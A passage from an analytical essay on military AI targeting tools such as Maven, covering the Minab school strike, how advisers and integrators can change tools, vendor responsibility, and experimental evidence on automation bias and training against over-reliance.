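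The advisers did not need to persuade a commander about each street, because the information became part of the map the staff already used. Sending a targeting technician was also shrewd, since artillery officers are more likely to adopt something that helps them do their own job. A defence official told The Intercept that the layer gave civilians a "better layer of protection", but that is one person's judgement, not backed by a count of strikes changed because of the layer. The layer also needs people to keep it current, and the centre lost most of its staff in the same year.

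### Instructions and reference material for a language model

An adviser can change what a language model writes without retraining it. The adviser can write standing instructions for how the model should answer, such as giving the date of the newest image or writing "unknown" where the file has no evidence. The adviser can also supply reference documents. The software usually searches these for passages related to the user's question and passes them to the model with the question.

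The civilian-protection centre did this with AskSage, the Army's general AI platform. It gave the platform its knowledge of how to prevent and respond to civilian harm, and so created a prototype assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians during operations. The centre and a company then connected the assistant to Maven and tested it in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercise. The corps' civil-affairs staff took 97 percent less time to validate information about the civilian environment, and three other corps asked for improved versions.

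The 97 percent figure measures speed, not accuracy. A saving of that size would cut a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. Staff could have spent as long as before judging whether the information was right only if that took no more than 3 percent of the original time, with the rest spent on work such as searching and copying. Otherwise they must have spent less time on judgement too, and the centre's report gives no accuracy figure that would show whether this did any harm.

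An adviser who saves nine hours on routine searches could still spend some of that time calling a local aid group or asking for a new photograph. A commander could also use the saved time to process 30 times as many targets, in which case none of it would go to examining each target more closely. The centre hoped that staff would use the time for other tasks, but the exercise did not show how a command would use it in a war.

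An adviser needs to know both the subject and how language models go wrong to write good instructions. To guard against errors like the false report about the Chinese ship, an instruction could require the model to quote the line of the manifest behind each claim and to keep "could be used for" separate from "is for". The model may still ignore the instruction or misquote the manifest, so someone has to check the quotes against the original. Reference material also goes out of date. An assistant with excellent guidance on civilian harm but a five-year-old map may give well-organised answers that are wrong because the town has changed.

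### What appears on the screen

Two displays can present the same model output and lead people to different decisions. Crootof blames a confusing navigation interface for the 2017 accident in which ten sailors on the USS John S. McCain died. A targeting screen that shows only "military facility" encourages the user to accept the label. Adding "newest image: seven years old" gives the user a reason to check it.

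The adviser has to know what decision the user is making and which missing fact would change it. If the target is a warehouse, that fact might be when workers arrive. For a report from a language model, it might be whether anyone has read the original documents. Design changes based on this knowledge take little work compared with retraining a model, and they apply to every target.

Users may not want them, though. Müller and colleagues cite a review of planning software that the US military tried in 2003. The software's users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer options.

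A simple screen helps a tired officer, so an adviser who fills it with caveats may achieve nothing. The space for caveats is also shrinking. In trials that Janes (2026) describes, soldiers used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A screen that size may only have room for a label and one warning, so the adviser has to choose the warning well.

Müller and colleagues point out that it is hard to find out which design works best. A headquarters has only a handful of senior users, who soon move to other posts, so advisers cannot compare two layouts across thousands of people as a shopping website can. They can test layouts on larger groups of junior officers, but a general may use the screen differently.

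### Maven after Minab

The best-known changes to Maven followed the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

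Some of this technology was available before the war. Military experts told Albergotti that people reviewed targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally request a computer comparison of satellite images. The comparison therefore depended on someone first suspecting a problem. The new functions appear to search for anomalies automatically, which is a real improvement if they use recent images and public maps rather than the record they are supposed to check.

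Maven still can't correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags a school and the staff drop the target, the old entry may remain in the database for someone else to find later. The Decoder reports that target vetting is optional under US doctrine, and that it is unclear whether anyone started it for the building in Minab. A warning from Maven will help less if the staff can skip vetting, the step at which they would act on it.

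These changes show that a command and a vendor can alter a tool within seven months of a disaster. They are weaker evidence that advisers can influence a tool, because the published account credits the command, the Maven office and the company. Civilian-harm specialists may have contributed, but according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, none had reviewed the site before the strike.

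Minab was also unusual in becoming famous. To correct a tool routinely, an adviser needs to know which strikes the tool influenced and what they hit. Otherwise, a model could mislabel one tanker a week without anyone connecting the mistakes. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that after strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official praised the role of AI in finding the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. By then, the Pentagon had abandoned the database meant to collect such cases.

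Official reviews can also be slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off its intelligence review of the Minab strike. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete halt would disrupt operations in the middle of a war, but a command could suspend one function, such as automatic ranking, while it finds out what went wrong.

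The centre's report on its assistant and these accounts of Maven's new functions show that people can change the tools, but they include no controlled comparison to show whether the changed tools make fewer mistakes. Such a comparison would be much easier to run than an experiment with whole staffs, because software can process the same old files twice. Testers would mix records they know to be outdated with sound ones, then run them all through the versions with and without the adviser's changes. If the changes raised the share of outdated records that the software flags from 50 to 70 percent, a test with about 100 outdated records would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The testers would also have to count false alarms, since software that flagged every record would catch all the outdated ones.

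### The people between developers and users

An adviser who wants a tool changed needs someone who can turn a complaint such as "this keeps mistaking water trucks for launchers" into a task for an engineer. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht call such people integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They tell developers how people will use it and teach users what its output means. Hardly anyone notices integrators when they do the job well, and when something fails, people tend to blame the design or the user rather than the integration.

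In 1942 Japanese forces repeatedly used the same codewords for places. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway, so the Americans broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues regard this as a failure of integration, because a mathematically strong code can still fail if nobody has taught its users how to avoid giving it away.

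Integrators would ideally join before developers build the model, help choose the data, and stay through testing, updates and emergency shutdowns. They may keep quiet about a problem because senior users outrank them, and a dissatisfied command can dismiss those who are outside consultants. But a command can't install the system without integrators, which gives them some bargaining power. Müller and colleagues leave open how integrators could or should use it.

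The account is conceptual, has not been tested by experiment, and concerns decisions to go to war. Mistakes are easier to identify in targeting, because investigators can often establish whether a building was a school, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened if a country had not started a war. Integrators in a targeting cell could therefore learn from their mistakes, provided the command records them.

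Some integrators work for the vendor. The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges* notes that Palantir's field engineers worked closely with the 18th Airborne Corps on improving Maven, including during several deployments abroad. An engineer sitting beside the users can fix a problem in days that might otherwise take months. But the engineer's employer also wants to sell the next contract, and may prefer fixes that add features over fixes that restrict the tool's use. An Army AI officer who understood the system well enough to check the engineer's work would help counter that preference.

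### When the vendor owns the model

How much an adviser can change depends on which part of the system is at fault. The centre could give AskSage new reference material without changing the underlying model. Changing a threshold may require the platform company's help, and changing the model's training requires the company that built the model. Defense One (2026) notes that Claude was only one part of the Maven system. A problem in Maven may therefore lie with Palantir, a model company or a government database, and an adviser may first have to work out which.

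Each party can blame another. After Minab, Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This division of responsibility is defensible, because a software company can't know what every building in Iran contains. Yet Palantir then added functions to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed", so it can evidently help find bad intelligence even if it does not accept responsibility for doing so.

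Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, told Janes that the company's system can be "adaptable to the requirement of the military". If so, an adviser's main task is to influence whoever writes the requirement. Palantir may also have commercial reasons to listen. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects the company's new emphasis on civilian protection with the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. Commercial interest can disappear quickly, so advisers would do better to get what they need into the contract.

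Advisers need access to logs and test results, control over thresholds, and advance notice when the vendor changes the model. They need the notice because a new version may do better on average but worse on the trucks in one region, and instructions that worked with the old model may not work with the new one. The tests should therefore be rerun after each change. The right to keep the old version until the tests are finished would be valuable, but a vendor may not want to maintain several versions.

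A military can also become too dependent on a model to remove it quickly. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the strikes on Iran began, but that the model was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. An adviser's objection won't remove a model faster than a presidential order can, so the command needs a way to switch off one function and do that work by hand.

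Vendors can set their own limits, as Anthropic did when it told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Crootof takes the warning seriously because military contractors usually have a strong incentive to overstate what their products can do, and the government largely shields them from liability for defects. The Pentagon responded by labelling the product a supply-chain risk, which may discourage other companies from speaking up. Crootof concludes that private companies are a structurally inadequate check. Another reason not to leave the matter to vendors is that they are unelected and could block a use that a commander and a lawyer have good grounds to approve.

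### Can staff trust the new check too much?

Adding an AI function to catch errors may give people something else to over-rely on. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag the stale intelligence on Minab, which it did not do, even though Palantir had not yet added functions for that purpose. Now that Maven displays such warnings, staff have a better reason to assume that intelligence without a warning has no problems.

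Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and careful staff catch 12 of them, or 60 percent. The command then adds a software check that catches half of the 20 before staff review the rest. If the staff stay equally careful, they catch six of the remaining ten and four get through. If they relax and catch just one, nine get through, compared with eight before the check was added. If they stop looking altogether, the software would have to catch 60 percent of the outdated records to match what the staff did without it.

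The check is still worth having, because most of the plausible combinations leave fewer errors than before, but it needs careful design. It has to use different evidence from the original record. It also has to distinguish "checked against an image from this week, no conflict found" from "no recent image available". If both appear as a blank space, a building the software could not check will look as safe as one it did check.

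The threshold matters here too, but advisers should usually prefer a looser one than for a list of targets, because a false alarm here only means checking a record again, while one on a target list could kill someone. The threshold can still be too loose. If the check wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 good records, staff get 49 false alarms along with ten real ones. With about five false alarms for every real one, staff may start to dismiss every warning.

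An adviser can test whether staff still check for outdated records themselves by slipping dummy files with such records into an exercise and switching off the warnings for those files. If staff catch 12 of 20 dummy files in the spring and 2 of 20 in the autumn, they have largely stopped checking.

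## What training changes

A command can use dummy files to teach staff how the software fails and to test whether they still check it. Armies can also teach people about AI in general, or train advisers in their own specialism. Each kind of training should reduce different errors.

| Training | What people learn | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| General course on AI | How models work and where they tend to go wrong | Commission errors and algorithm aversion that come from false beliefs about AI |
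| Practice with one tool, including its failures | How this tool fails and how to check it | Commission errors if the tool gives wrong advice in practice, omission errors if it misses things |
| Specialist course for advisers | What to look for that the tool and the staff may miss, such as signs of civilian use | Errors the rest of the staff has let through |

### Practising with a tool that fails

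Psychologists in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft to test practice with failures. When the life-support system developed a fault, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the diagnosis against gauges and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds.

In an early version of the experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some operators saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 follow-up by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that the first group later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but not that it made fewer commission errors. The first group also checked the system no more than the others did when the aid was silent.

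The follow-up tested 23 engineering students with the opposite failure, in which the aid missed faults. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in practice. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with misses. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so the first group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

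At the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had practised with missed faults did no better than the others, so the practice had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The groups were tiny, which makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but a gap as wide as 80 to 18 percent is unlikely to be chance.

For a targeting cell, this suggests that analysts who train with mislabelled trucks will learn to question labels, but may not learn to look for a clinic that triggered no warning. To teach both skills, organisers would have to include both kinds of error in the exercise.

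*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a better result for commission errors, from an experiment with 88 students. Half of them saw the aid give a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. When it gave another at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no failure. The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything. That is encouraging for training, although the longest sessions lasted only two hours. Over the course of a war, a command would probably have to repeat the practice, and these experiments don't show how often.

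Eleven students in all followed the final false diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of the five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. An instructor who only checks whether an analyst opened the older images would miss this kind of error. Asking the analyst to write down what each image shows would be a better exercise.

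*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review from the same year, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even after practice, nearly one student in five missed the first fault that the aid did not flag.

### What a general course on AI does

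A general course on AI is cheaper than practice with a tool, and an army can give the same course to everybody. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a very short version on 36 Estonian school pupils. One group spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, while the other read only a brief introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight mathematics puzzles alongside ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

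| | Brief introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right answers accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Gap | 25 points | 14 points |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance on AI as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. That definition fits these results well. A pupil who always did this would have a gap of 100 points. The full text made pupils more reluctant to accept any answer, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling which answers were wrong.

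The drop in accepted right answers was statistically significant, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was not. With so few pupils, the data are compatible with a reduction in over-reliance of about 27 points or an increase of about 13. The paper's title therefore states its conclusion more firmly than the evidence supports. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier studies in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One of those texts warned specifically that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. It may have worked because it told readers when to doubt the AI, though the studies also differed in other ways.

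Longer courses do not eliminate over-reliance either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 physicians in the trial with errors planted in ChatGPT's output had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who saw the errors still did worse than those who did not. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show how much the course helped, if at all.

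A short course might even do harm. In the nine-country study, people's readiness to change their answers after AI advice rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If so, an afternoon of impressive demonstrations could take an officer who knows almost nothing about AI to the point where people are most ready to change their answers on its advice.

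The curve can't establish this because it compares different people at one moment, not the same people before and after a course. Those in the middle may be enthusiasts who read about AI because they already trusted it. By contrast, the Estonian pupils accepted less advice after a short text. More knowledge also doesn't always improve self-assessment. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who worked with AI overrated their own performance, and those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately.

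In a short course, what instructors teach probably matters more than how much they teach. They could start with the failures of the tool the officers will use, then have each officer work through a set of files with planted errors. Seeing that they accepted four bad targets out of ten will give officers a better idea of their own limits than receiving a certificate.

### Designs that make people check

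People forget their training and move to other posts, so some researchers have tried to build reminders into the tool, most simply as a warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of fictional tissue samples with an AI's help. People were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when told it was wrong 20 percent of the time than when told it was right 80 percent of the time. An AI officer could apply this now by briefing the error rate instead of the accuracy.

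The protection was only partial. In the third experiment, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. The AI in these experiments kept making the same kind of error, as a model does when it mislabels one type of tanker.

People may trust a tool more when they know its error rate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an automated detector. Those who knew its false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not. They also kept roughly the same standard for calling something a mine whether the detector raised many false alarms or few, while the uninformed group's standard changed with the detector's false-alarm rate.

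A stricter measure makes users commit to an answer, or spend time weighing the case, before they can accept the machine's. Extra time alone may only make people more sceptical. The Estonian pupils who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs get users to engage critically and verify the output independently. Simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks (2026)* takes a condition from earlier research, that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also describes links that take the user from each assertion to its source. If a system identifies a truck as a probable launcher,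 a link to last week's photograph may meet that condition, but a paragraph explaining the identification does not.

Evaluators can easily mistake obedience for good judgement when they test such designs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, some people saw only an AI's overall advice, and others also saw separate advice for each type of data, explanations, or both. People relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8 percent of trials with the plainest display and 66.9 percent with the richest. But the displays changed how often people followed the AI, not how well they separated right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent.

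If a tool is right 90 percent of the time, officers trained to accept all its advice would score 90 percent on this kind of measure without stopping any errors. Evaluators therefore have to report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial, tested a warning display with 72 physicians who had AI training. They worked on six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians saw the display, which showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

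Both groups had training, so the display had an effect beyond that of training alone. The trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light produced that effect. A targeting cell should be especially wary of the traffic light, because three models that read the same outdated file could all rate it green.

### Losing the skill to check

Training people to catch the machine's errors is of little use if they can no longer do the job themselves. Clinicians detected tumours less well without AI after three months of using it, which suggests that people can lose skills quickly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a similar problem in the spacecraft simulation, where people did worse by hand after working with the most automated aid.

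People may also pick up the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, in a task that people could do well without help. Warnings reduced this effect in the new experiments. An analyst who has spent months with a model that calls every fuel tanker a launcher may start making the same mistake. Hiding the model's label from the analyst would then no longer give the command an independent opinion.

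The loss could extend to moral judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach US Army officers, follow Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. They argue that a commander who keeps accepting the software's answers gets less practice at noticing what matters morally, even if the answers are good. They call this "moral deskilling" and want military education to train officers against over-reliance whenever it trains them to use AI. They also say that officers who routinely ignore useful AI tools may lack prudence. Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements of officers' judgement.

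A command could slow the loss of analysts' unaided skill by having them work without the software occasionally, for example on one shift in twenty. Their results on those shifts would show whether the skill was declining. Reichenbach and colleagues made a similar check before their experiment, admitting only students who had passed a test in diagnosing faults by hand.

### Whether training explains the cadets' results

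The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and Kahn and colleagues suspect that training is part of the reason. All cadets learn about military technology and the basics of AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". About 14 percent of the cadets got both AI knowledge questions right, compared with 0.3 percent of the public in the nine-country study. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

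One of the paper's results counts against AI knowledge as the reason the cadets did better than the civilians. When the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, opinions of it and practice scores, the gap between the groups remained, and none of these factors predicted who followed wrong advice. If the cadets did better because they knew more about AI, the adjustment should have narrowed the gap, though the measure of that knowledge was crude and may have missed the part that mattered. Lessons in decision-making or general military training could also have helped, or West Point may admit people who are already careful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause.

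An easy first step would be to give new cadets the aircraft test in their first week. If they already resisted wrong advice as well as the older cadets did, selection would be a more likely explanation than training.

To measure what training adds, researchers would have to assign it at random. The compulsory course that supplied the participants has 529 cadets, which is enough for this. Half of the classes, chosen at random, could take a module on AI tools in the autumn and the other half in the spring, with a test for everyone in between. Assigning whole classes would limit how much trained cadets passed on to untrained ones, and every cadet would still take the module. In the test, cadets would answer before seeing any advice. The tool would be right most of the time, and some problems would appear without a warning so that researchers could also count omission errors.

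Suppose the module cut the rate of following wrong advice from 18 to 8 percent, about the gap between the civilians and the cadets. The researchers would need about 180 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, if every answer were independent. At five per cadet, that is 36 cadets per group. But the answers would not be fully independent, because classmates resemble each other and each cadet answers several times, so 100 cadets per group would be safer. Such a study would be far easier to arrange than an exercise with more than 50 staffs, although it would show the effect of one module and not of a West Point education.

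A trial in Chongqing, China, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice (2026)*, used much the same design. It randomly assigned 24 classes, with 480 vocational students in total, to an AI tool, a step-by-step decision procedure, both or neither. After four weekly lessons with progressively fewer prompts, the students judged a fixed set of AI recommendations, some of them wrong, without prompts. The investigator registered the trial only after it had ended, and the registry gives no results, but it does list how many students took part. One test measured how students revised their answers after advice. In the group that had learned the procedure with AI, 114 of 120 students took it, compared with 103 of 120 in the group that had used AI alone. If the weaker students dropped out, the comparison would be unfair.

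### Courses for advisers

The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre gave 212 people basic training in reducing civilian harm before the cuts, according to The Intercept. They came from the regional military commands, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and other agencies. This spread was sensible, because an intelligence analyst who knows how a school can end up on a target list may prevent an error that an adviser would otherwise have to catch. But 212 is very few compared with the more than 100,000 people who now use Maven. The centre has nine staff left and would struggle to train many more.

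The figure counts people who completed the training, so it is little evidence of whether they later questioned more targets. None of the experiments above tested a course for advisers either. Instructors could run a fairly simple test by giving trained and untrained staff the same target files, some with signs of a school or clinic that the software had not flagged, and recording who asked about them. If training raised the share of these sites that staff spotted from 40 to 60 percent, about 95 such files in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The test would need somewhat more files if the same people reviewed several.

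Much of the other training offered or discussed is for people who use AI or command those who do. Ringquist and Thompson mention an Army guide to data literacy for commanders and staffs that lists automation as one of seven biases. Knowing the name of a bias is only general knowledge, and the students in Berlin who had only heard that their aid could fail did badly the first time it missed a fault. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose training operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail. They do not list lawyers or civilian-harm advisers, who also need to know what a confidence score means before they can object to a decision based on one.

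### What governments have promised

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under its training provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should ensure that people who use military AI or approve its use are "trained so they sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". One stated purpose is to reduce the risk of automation bias. The wording covers the analyst and the commander, but arguably not a lawyer or civilian-harm adviser who neither uses the system nor approves its use.

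A group of government experts is discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Changes to the screen or the approval procedure would count, as well as training. But the talks are about autonomous weapons, so a state could argue that the text does not apply to software that leaves the decision to a person. The text also does not set a length for the training or require a state to test whether it works, so a government could claim to have complied by showing its officers a half-hour video.

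Some proposals go beyond training individuals. In an article on decisions to go to war, Yee-Kuang Heng argues that governments should strengthen education and the habit of challenging assumptions together with institutions, such as audit trails, organisational culture and intelligence-sharing with partners. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person in the chain of command to answer for each engagement that uses AI to find targets or recommend force, and they want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. A military generating 1,000 targets a day would need far more reviewers or far fewer targets to do this.

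Heng is probably right that these reforms depend on each other, because staff can use their training only on targets they have time to check. If, for example, they have time to check a quarter of the targets and catch 40 percent of the errors among those, they catch 10 percent of all errors. A course that raises the 40 percent to 70 would bring the total to 17.5 percent. Giving them time to check half of the targets, without the course, would bring it to 20 percent, and doing both would bring it to 35 percent.
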